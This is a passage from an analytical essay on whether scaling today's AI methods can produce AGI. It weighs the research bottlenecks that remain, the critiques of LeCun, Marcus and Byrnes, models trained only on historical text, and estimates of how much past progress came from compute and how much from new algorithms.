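- Business as usual is incremental research and engineering.
- A standard breakthrough is an advance about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.
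- A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did.

They then went through the abilities on which GPT-5 had lost many points.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Business as usual |
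| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on visual puzzles when they received them as text | Business as usual |
| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the leading laboratories | Business as usual |
| Speed | Models were slow at some tasks with images, sound or computers, but were getting faster each year | Business as usual |
| Working memory for images and sound | On a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below people | Business as usual |
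| Hallucination (stating false facts) | GPT-5 hallucinated on over 30% of questions in one test, Anthropic's models far less often | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

Some of these grades are well supported. If one company's models hallucinate much less than another's, known methods can already remove much of the problem. Visual reasoning improved by 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and would have reached the human average in another 10 months at the same pace.

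The grade for intuitive physics is much weaker. Models that perform near chance provide no trend to extrapolate, and Khoja and Hiscott mainly rely on general progress to improve this ability along with the others. They mention that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, has argued that intuitive physics may need more fundamental advances.

Long-term memory storage fits the definition of a research bottleneck better than anything else in the table, because its score stayed at zero while almost everything else improved. Developers fix a model's parameters at the end of training, so the model cannot store new experience in them. Khoja and Hiscott think a solution requires a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. They point out that the leading companies are now working on the problem, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees many possible solutions close to existing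 methods, such as updating the parameters while the model reads its context. This shows that researchers have ideas to try, but not that any of them works, so whether the problem requires a breakthrough or a paradigm shift is largely a guess.

Khoja and Hiscott conclude that AGI may need only one standard breakthrough and a lot of ordinary research, which is surprisingly close to McGrew's view that no fundamental idea is missing. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

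### Longer lists and a common cause

Some critics of scaling count more unsolved problems. Besides continual learning, they name five:

- Hierarchical planning means breaking a large task into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, while adjusting the plan when something goes wrong.
- Learning from video is harder than learning from text, because video has no natural unit like the token. Predicting every pixel involves far too many possibilities.
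- Data efficiency means learning from a few examples, as people often do.
- Generalisation means coping with situations that the training data did not cover well.
- Reliability matters because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, suspects that several of these problems share a deeper cause. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and that this seems to be the most fundamental problem.

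Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but today's models are more like the first. Sutskever thinks evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which our distant ancestors did not do. If people learn even these from little data, they probably have a better way of learning, and researchers might be able to find it. He also thinks human neurons may do more computation than researchers believe, in which case scale could explain some of the difference.

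If Sutskever is right, one discovery could remove several bottlenecks. A system that generalised as well as people do would need less data and make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and it might also learn more easily on the job. Researchers would then have fewer separate problems to solve, but generalisation itself could be very hard.

In an interview, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas research might not produce a good idea. But he does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expects a new age of research, this time with big computers. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that, three days after the interview came out, he clarified that scaling would continue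 to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Outsiders cannot easily evaluate this, because Sutskever does not want to reveal what he thinks the missing principle is. He also has an interest in the answer, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors, and so needs ideas to matter more than chips. His position has some historical support. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had proved itself at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A laboratory may therefore be able to find the right idea with little compute but need much more to confirm it.

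Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Hannah Fry in *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025) that he bets AGI will need both scaling and innovation, and that the company puts about half its effort into each. He sees diminishing returns from scaling but thinks they are still well worth the investment. The missing pieces he names include learning after release, knowing when an answer is uncertain, and consistency, since models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make trivial mistakes. An even split is a sensible hedge when nobody knows how far either approach will go, so we can infer little from it about how many breakthroughs Hassabis thinks remain.

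Khoja and Hiscott, Sutskever, Hassabis and the critics with the longer list all consider continual learning important. Their agreement is some evidence that the gap is real, though they did not reach it independently; Khoja and Hiscott, for instance, cite Hassabis on memory. Their lists otherwise differ, and some researchers prefer not to list any bottlenecks. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a short post that collects such opinions, quotes John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, as saying "it's hard to know what we need."

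### Why some problems have to wait

There are three reasons to expect some of the work to happen in sequence, even though different teams could work on all the missing abilities at once.

One solution can depend on another. A model needs to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. Ten thousand attempts at a problem will produce about ten successes to reward if the model solves it once in a thousand tries, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in a billion. This helps explain why reasoning models came after large pretrained models. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, in a similar order, first to imitate 971,000 games between people and then to improve by playing against itself. Hassabis expects general systems to learn to use human knowledge reliably before they can discover knowledge for themselves.

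This reason applies only to some pairs of problems. Researchers can improve a system's hearing, for example, without first solving long-term memory. The dependencies probably look more like several short chains than one long one.

A gap can also remain hidden until researchers have closed an earlier one. Hassabis says that each of the current flaws can be fixed "and then you can see what's left". When models were bad at reasoning in general, that weakness seemed to explain their low scores on the visual puzzles in Khoja and Hiscott's table. Once models could solve the puzzles as text, it became clear that much of the remaining difficulty was in seeing them. Similarly, a model that loses track of its work after an hour fails too early for anyone to notice that it cannot remember last week.

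The third reason is that researchers tend to fix the most common failures first. An AI agent might have a long list of possible failures, where the most common happens once an hour on average and each of the others is 10% rarer than the one before. Together they cause ten failures an hour, so the agent works for 6 minutes on average before failing. If each new version removes the seven most common failures that remain, the failure rate falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of its previous value, and the average working time slightly more than doubles. After ten versions it is about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

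In this model, performance improves along a smooth exponential curve even though researchers fix problems one after another. People often cite smooth curves as evidence for scaling, but a long series of small fixes could produce the same curve. The order of the fixes is also partly a choice, because a laboratory with twice as many researchers could fix 14 failures per version. However, extra staff cannot fix a failure that nobody has seen yet.

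### Four bottlenecks in series and in parallel

A simple example shows how much the order matters. Suppose four bottlenecks remain and the time to solve each is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1.5 years, so the chance of solving one in the next month does not depend on how long researchers have already worked on it. This assumption is crude but not unreasonable for problems where nobody knows how close the answer is.

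If researchers have to solve the problems in series, the average total is 4 × 1.5 = 6 years. Three years is twice the average time for one problem, so the chance of solving all four within three years is

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 14%

If four teams can work in parallel, the first solution arrives after 1.5/4 years on average. The next takes another 1.5/3 years, then 1.5/2, then 1.5, for a total of about 3.1 years. The chance that all four teams finish within three years is

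(1 − e⁻²)⁴ ≈ 56%

The table adds two cases in between.

| Arrangement | Average time | Chance of finishing within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| All four in series | 6 years | 14% |
| In series, but research speed doubles after the second solution | 4.5 years | 29% |
| Two separate chains of two problems each | 4.1 years | 35% |
| All four in parallel | 3.1 years | 56% |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on which problems remain and how hard each is, and still differ by a factor of four on the chance of AGI within three years.

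The parallel case assumes that every problem has a full team from the beginning. Suppose instead that one laboratory divides its staff and compute equally among the unsolved problems. In Greenblatt's formula from the first section, the exponents for labour and compute add up to one, so a team with a quarter of the resources works at a quarter of the speed. Four such teams will produce their first solution after 1.5 years on average, just as one full team would on a single problem. If the laboratory redivides everything among the remaining problems after each solution, each further solution also takes 1.5 years on average, and the average total is still 6 years. Working in parallel saves time only if it brings in more people and chips, or if a single problem cannot make good use of all the existing ones. The second condition is quite likely to hold, since a large team working on one idea will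 duplicate some of its own work.

Hidden problems make the parallel case less favourable too. A fifth problem would add 1.5 years to the series. In the parallel case, it would add only 0.3 years if researchers knew about it from the start, but the full 1.5 years if it appeared only after they had solved the other four.

### Hindsight and money

Supporters of scaling can object that people draw up these lists of bottlenecks after the fact. Any system that falls short of AGI will be bad at something, and critics can easily call that weakness the bottleneck. If the next model overcomes it, they can name another.

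The ten-ability list is fairly well protected against this, because psychologists developed the categories before the current dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. But researchers had to choose the weights and adapt the tests for AI, and hindsight could influence both. Burnell and colleagues also drew on established psychology, but chose a different set of ten. Their list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), but has no separate categories for mathematics or speed.

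The theory behind the ten-ability list may also miss some abilities. Psychologists derived it largely from differences between people's test results. If nearly all healthy adults have an ability to the same degree, those differences would hardly reveal it, even if machines lacked it completely.

The best protection against hindsight is to name beforehand a gap, a test for it and how large an advance is needed to close it. Khoja and Hiscott did this, so results from later models can prove them wrong. Sutskever's claim that something important will still be missing is much harder to test, because he does not say what it is. Still, the general expectation that more ideas would be needed has held up reasonably well. Some people felt around the release of GPT-4 that something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use followed, as the post that quotes Schulman notes.

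Another objection is that the listed bottlenecks are real but will be removed quickly, because naming a bottleneck attracts the money to remove it. The leading laboratories can raise tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. If investors believed that only one problem remained before AGI, they could fund researchers in every field that might help, from mathematics to neurobiology, and it would hardly matter if most of the money were wasted. If the extra money halved the average time for each of the four problems above, solving them one after another would take 3 years on average. The chance of finishing within three years would rise from 14% to 57%, about the same as in the parallel case.

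This is a serious objection to long timelines, but money helps much more when researchers have many different ideas to try. Under the exponential assumption, ten teams with independent approaches would cut the average wait to a tenth, while ten teams with the same approach might hardly reduce it. Sutskever complains that the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas". Investors also cannot fund work on a problem nobody has identified, so money should shorten the wait for continual learning, a known problem, more than the wait for a solution to whatever problem appears next.

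## The case that today's methods cannot become general at any scale

A third group of researchers thinks neither more compute nor a series of repairs will turn a language model into AGI, because pretraining and reinforcement learning are the wrong kind of method. Their reasons differ, so one could be right even if the others are wrong.

They also differ in how much of current practice they reject. Yann LeCun's alternative is still a neural network that learns from data, so on the loose reading he would count as a supporter of scaling. Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with a different kind of system, and Steven Byrnes expects a different learning algorithm altogether.

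### LeCun: text is the easy part

LeCun won the Turing Award in 2018 and spent years as a chief scientist at Meta. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun argued in a 2022 paper that any system that plans and acts in the real world needs one, according to 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026). A system has to foresee the results of its actions to choose sensibly between them.

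A language model can assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, but no model can assign one to every possible video frame. Even a small greyscale image, 256 by 256 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^157,826 possible versions.

A model could instead predict one best image, but then training favours a blurred average. Suppose a ball is equally likely to land on the left or the right pixel, and a pixel has the value 1 if the ball is there and 0 if not. A model that always predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so 1 on average. A model that predicts 0.5 for both pixels always has a lower squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, even though that image never occurs.

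Video generators avoid the blur by producing one sharp possibility at a time. LeCun's deeper objection is that most of the detail is not worth predicting in the first place. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, not how each leaf beside the road will move. He therefore proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions in an abstract representation. In simplified form, training minimises

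error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is what the system has seen and y is what comes next. The encoder E turns each into a list of numbers, and the predictor P predicts the second list from the first. Because the error depends only on the lists, the encoder can leave out the leaves. It could also produce the same list for everything, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

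Some evidence supports LeCun's diagnosis. 蒋 describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had apparently learned what directions look like without learning a usable map.

LeCun's favourite comparison is less convincing. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, whereas nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But the teenager has already spent more than a decade watching things move. Self-driving cars do not mainly rely on language models, and world models have not produced a car that can drive itself everywhere either, so the limits of these cars show that the physical world is hard for every existing method.

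In the same talk, LeCun accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which he described as having predictable sequences. This is a large concession, because if models can master those subjects without the kind of world model LeCun proposes, they may also be able to master most other desk work. His remaining claim is about physical skill and common sense about objects, which matter more under some definitions of AGI than others.

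It is also unclear how much a world model would add. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, complains that the term now means whatever current AI lacks. She says researchers do not know which parts of the world such a model should cover, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would lead to general intelligence.

A system built on a language model would prove LeCun wrong if it could learn an unfamiliar physical job, such as operating a new kind of robot, from a few hours of practice. He still regarded large language models as a dead end in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. At a computer vision conference that September, he argued against pixel prediction, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲：「预测像素」是伪命题，JEPA 也并非凭空而来*.

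### Marcus: rules that hold for every case

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made his central argument long before ChatGPT, in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He described a small network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. All the training examples, such as 0110 and 1010, end in 0. When the network receives 1111, it typically outputs 1110.

The reason is that training changes each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The last input is always 0 in training, so its connections never change, and the network learns to make the last output 0 every time. A person who sees the same examples will usually infer the rule "the output equals the input", which holds for any input. Marcus concludes that reliable abstraction needs symbolic parts, meaning explicit variables, rules and records like those in an ordinary computer program.

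Modern language models can copy numbers, but this only partly answers Marcus's objection, because their training data contain ones and zeros in every position and so do not have the gap in his example. The same failure may reappear wherever the data are thin, and no amount of data covers every situation.

A better reply is that models can now use symbols. A model that writes and runs a one-line copying program will copy every number correctly, including numbers unlike any it has seen. People who count tools as part of the system can say that today's methods have acquired the symbolic parts Marcus asked for, and Marcus's supporters can say that this vindicates him. The dispute then becomes whether the network can recognise by itself which rule applies, since a program that implements the wrong rule is of little use.

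Researchers could test the claim that networks cannot abstract reliably by inventing rules after a model's training has ended, showing it a few examples of each, and having it apply them without tools to much longer and stranger inputs. Near-perfect results would refute the claim. If models failed this test but passed it with tools, Marcus would be right about networks but wrong about what developers can build from them.

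In spring 2026, Marcus saw growing support for his position among the people who run AI companies. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he quotes OpenAI's chief executive betting that researchers can find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an earlier type of network for text. Altman predicts in the quote that such an architecture exists, but he does not say that AGI depends on it, which is what Marcus's title implies.

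Marcus also lists Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun as people who no longer believe in pure scaling. The list is fair, but the three expect different remedies, and Hassabis still devotes about half of his company's effort to scaling. Their agreement is much stronger evidence against the strict reading of the scaling claim than against neural networks.

### Byrnes: a simple algorithm that nobody has found

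Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2025 that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, which starts with almost no knowledge. The algorithm's design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small and also has to describe the rest of the body. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes infers that a simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that language models do not use it.

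In this view, language models get nearly all their power from imitating people. Imitation makes them capable quickly, but existing human knowledge limits how capable they can become. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. Developers of language models would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. A person needs neither, and can open a restaurant with no experience and work it out along the way.

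Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to need very little computation, perhaps no more than a single gaming graphics card can provide, even for training. One rough estimate is that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ for its models in 2026 is about 330 times higher. Estimates for the brain are very uncertain, but they fit the idea that people learn more efficiently than AI models do.

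The brain proves that a better learner is possible, but not that it has a simple design or differs greatly from a transformer. The cortex may itself be a large prediction machine. If so, language models may lack only the equivalent of other brain regions, such as those that handle motivation, and developers could add these as components. Byrnes's evidence about people would then support the bottleneck view from the previous section.

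Other architectures for language have roughly matched the transformer without clearly beating it. Some of Byrnes's critics take this as a sign that the choice of algorithm matters little and most gains come from scale. But these architectures all learn by predicting text, so their similar performance could equally reflect a limit of that shared approach.

The claim about a ceiling has held up less well. Reinforcement learning lets a model try things that no person has written down, as long as a program can check the result. By late 2026 models had proved theorems that mathematicians had not, so existing human knowledge was not the limit, at least in mathematics. Byrnes's argument is stronger for work like running the restaurant, where feedback is slow and attempts can't be graded automatically. It would fail there too if a language model could enter an unfamiliar line of business, without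 special data or a simulator, and build a successful company on its own.

Byrnes's position gives no clear date for AGI. Some readers find it reassuring, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. But a human lifetime's worth of computation cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so many more groups can now afford to search for it. If Byrnes is right that small experiments are enough, AGI could arrive with little warning from a group that few people are watching.

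### The abstraction barrier

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner, called the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. They are very good at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but may have no way to form new ones from raw data. The paper, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised, is mainly about the step from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large organisations of experts at virtually everything.

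Lerchner argues on philosophical grounds that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, and that an experiencing agent has to connect symbols to physical reality. Readers who reject this premise can still accept the weaker, practical claim that training on human text does not teach a system to form its own concepts.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and they suggest that the barrier might hold a single system at about that level. Most people never invent a concept like force, so a system that can't do so could still meet this definition. The barrier would prevent AGI only under a stricter definition, such as Legg's "full AGI", which includes developing new scientific theories.

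The paper reports a "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining and fine-tuning a model whose parameters then stay fixed is not enough for AGI, even with long reasoning and tools. It distinguishes between evolutions of these methods, such as continual learning and much longer memory, and paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures. It says AGI will require some of the evolutions but leaves open whether it will also require a paradigm shift. It also says today's methods may develop "relatively smoothly towards AGI and beyond", mostly by adding components. This puts the paper closer to the bottleneck view than to LeCun's or Byrnes's.

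Genewein and colleagues do not rule out a deeper problem, though, and are most concerned about faults that would make large, ready-made datasets unsuitable for training. One is that a model trained on records of other people's actions can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about facts it hasn't observed. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug after seeing a positive blood test, but the records include only the prescriptions. A model that imitates them may prescribe the drug by guesswork, then infer from its own prescription that the patient's test was positive. More records of the same kind would not fix this, because they never show what happens when someone prescribes without the test. Practice in which the model sees the results of its own actions could help.

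Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, makes a stronger claim about discovery in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes induction, which finds a general rule in many cases, from deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump behind a theory like general relativity. Einstein had very few observations that required a new theory of gravity, so the data held hardly any pattern to find.

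This directly challenges the compressor argument for scaling, because a theory that explains only a few odd measurements saves very little storage. Supporters of that argument could answer that Einstein was compressing theories as well as data. Newton's account of gravity conflicted with special relativity, and one theory that replaced both would be a simpler description of everything physicists knew. Zahavy proposes models of the physical world that a system can use to imagine experiments, a remedy close to LeCun's.

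An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues supports the sceptics. They gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. As 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of a *Nature* article, the model learned something useful but not the law. It produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. The study's lead author, Keyon Vafa, stresses in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team was asking only whether AI has so far progressed from predictions to world models, not whether it can.

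In May 2026, however, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier, and Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance. The system introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. If he is right, the barrier is not absolute. The revised version of *From AGI to ASI* cites several of the mathematical results from autumn 2026 but keeps the hypothesis. It suggests that rapid progress on tests may reflect mastery of what people have already defined and can check.

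A system would clearly refute this argument if it started from raw measurements, formed a concept that appears nowhere in its training text, and used that concept to make better predictions. It is hard to show that an ordinary model has done this, because nobody can search all of its training text for a half-formed version of the concept.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

In February 2026, Hassabis suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The system could not simply remember the answer, because it would not be in the training data.

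Passing would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view, but it would not completely settle the question of the abstraction barrier, because the model would not have to form every concept from raw data. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. A model would still have to connect these ideas and do some very difficult mathematics.

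Genewein and colleagues suggest a harder version, in which a model is trained on as much text as a modern one, but the only science in that text is pre-Newtonian. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reach general relativity. That is probably true, but no individual in 1650 could have done so either. Getting there took thousands of people more than two centuries, with new instruments and experiments. A fair comparison would give a large population of models the same opportunities.

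Several teams have tried to build such historical models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists of the time. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks into independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. According to 张, it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics without understanding it. Hla even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift, which hints at a large part of the solution.

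*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether the model could discover general relativity, but researchers could test it on later inventions, such as Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. So far the team has tested it on a simpler task, writing programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff. Given some example programs, the model can write a few very short ones of its own. In one case, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance on this test improves slowly with model size but remains far below that of models trained on code.

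Historical models also have problems that have little to do with intelligence:

- Later facts leak in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. The 1930 model knows about Roosevelt's New Deal and the division of Germany.
- Old books have to go through text recognition software, which makes many mistakes. With conventional software, a model learned only 30% as efficiently as it did from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.
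- Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to help turn theirs into a conversation partner, which can bring in modern ideas.

The greatest difficulty is that these models are small. By the rule of thumb from the first section, talkie took about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or 2 × 10²², operations to train, which is about a five-thousandth of 10²⁶. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cutoff much closer to Hassabis's date but only about 7 billion parameters, and Hla's model has about 3 billion. Nobody would expect a modern model this small to produce a new theory of physics.

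Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a 50-billion-parameter model trained with 3 × 10²³ operations, about 330 times fewer than 10²⁶. The failures so far are therefore weak evidence about what today's methods could do at full size. A success would be much more informative than a failure, if the team could rule out leaks.

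### Could a flawed method find a better one?

Even if language models can never become AGI, they may still help researchers build it. Genewein and colleagues point out that systems below the level of AGI may speed up research into their replacements. According to Marcus, Altman also hopes to find a new architecture with AI's help. Someone who accepts LeCun's whole diagnosis could therefore still expect AGI within a few years.

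How well this reply works depends on which critic is right. It is strongest against Byrnes. If the missing algorithm is simple and researchers can find it with small experiments, the search needs programming, some mathematics and a lot of trial and error, all of which AI systems can do. Suppose one promising idea in 10,000 is right. People who test 500 ideas a year would need about 20 years on average to find it, while AI systems that test a hundred times as many would need about ten weeks.

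The same calculation shows how the reply could fail, since testing ideas faster does not help if the right one is not among them. If Zahavy is right that language models cannot make the jump to a new explanation, they may produce thousands of variations on existing methods without finding the idea that matters. People would still have to supply that idea, though they could test it much sooner. LeCun's programme has a different limit, because a robot that learns by handling objects has to wait for the objects to move, however quickly the AI researchers think.

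A language model with no original ideas could make a group of human researchers much faster by writing all their code and running all their experiments. Some of Byrnes's critics overlook this when they object that a model would need to surpass human researchers before it could invent a better method, and would then already be close to AGI.

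## How much past progress came from compute and how much from new ideas

If most past progress came from more compute, adding compute will probably produce more progress, but if most of it came from new methods, further progress depends on researchers continuing to find them. Supporters and critics of scaling often cite the same models as evidence for opposite conclusions, partly because there is more than one way to divide the credit between compute and methods.

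### Splitting progress into two factors

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Suppose a laboratory needs 10²⁵ operations in 2024 to train a model that scores 130 on some index. A year later it needs only 2 × 10²⁴ for the same score, so its methods have become five times as efficient. If it also trains a new flagship with four times the 2024 amount of compute, matching that model with 2024 methods would take 4 × 5 = 20 times that amount. This 20-fold increase is the growth in "effective compute". Because the factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the credit between them. Algorithms get ln 5 / ln 20, or about 54%, and compute gets the other 46%.

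*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

A 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in roughly the same period, so algorithms account for about 38% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

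A newer estimate is much higher. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so models from different years have rarely taken all the same tests. Ho and colleagues therefore place models and benchmarks on one scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the parameter a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If some models share even a few tests, the others can be compared through them. At a sixfold reduction per year, the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.6 months. A result that took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two.

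The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, algorithms account for 56% of progress under the sixfold estimate and 42% under the 2.83-fold estimate. The estimates may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Benchmark scores reflect everything developers do to a finished model, including post-training, whereas the 2024 study measured how well models predict text.

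Neither number measures new ideas alone, because algorithmic progress includes everything except the number of operations, such as better data. One research team claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its new web dataset, although most older datasets in its comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead lists data as a driver of progress separate from compute and algorithmic efficiency. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix, which is ordinary engineering even if it counts as algorithmic progress.

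Measuring progress at a fixed performance level can also mislead. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) point out in *GATE*, a model of how AI automation affects the economy, that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it creates new ones. A sixfold efficiency gain in reproducing last year's model does not necessarily give a sixfold advantage in building next year's, and AGI requires new abilities.

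### Gains that appear only at scale

The example above multiplies compute and algorithms as separate factors. This works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

Researchers removed known improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most had each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction because some overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, still left the total below 100-fold.

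Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the older LSTM, which it replaced in the years after 2017, at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and they extrapolated it to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

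| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements that nobody tested might explain the gap. The original estimate of 22,000 may also be too high. Whitfill argued in 2025 that it could be about ten times too large, because newer methods also tended to run on more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

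When a method's advantage grows with scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after the last new idea. Suppose a new architecture doubles efficiency at 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² operations, it gives a 32-fold gain. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so efficiency relative to the old architecture rises by 53% a year. This would be measured as steady algorithmic progress, even though researchers had made only one discovery and then increased compute.

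The measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

How well the strict reading of "scaling alone" fits past progress depends on when one fixes the recipe. Someone who bet on scaling up the LSTM in 2012 would have missed a 352-fold gain, but fixing the recipe in 2017, when the transformer already existed, would have meant missing at most about a tenfold gain (3.7 × 2.6) by 2023. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over those six years at the usual rate, so it would account for about four-fifths of the progress. Even if the unexplained factor of 6.5 also arose in those years, compute would still account for two-thirds. This is some of the best evidence for Gwern's view that researchers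 needed one good architecture and could then scale it.

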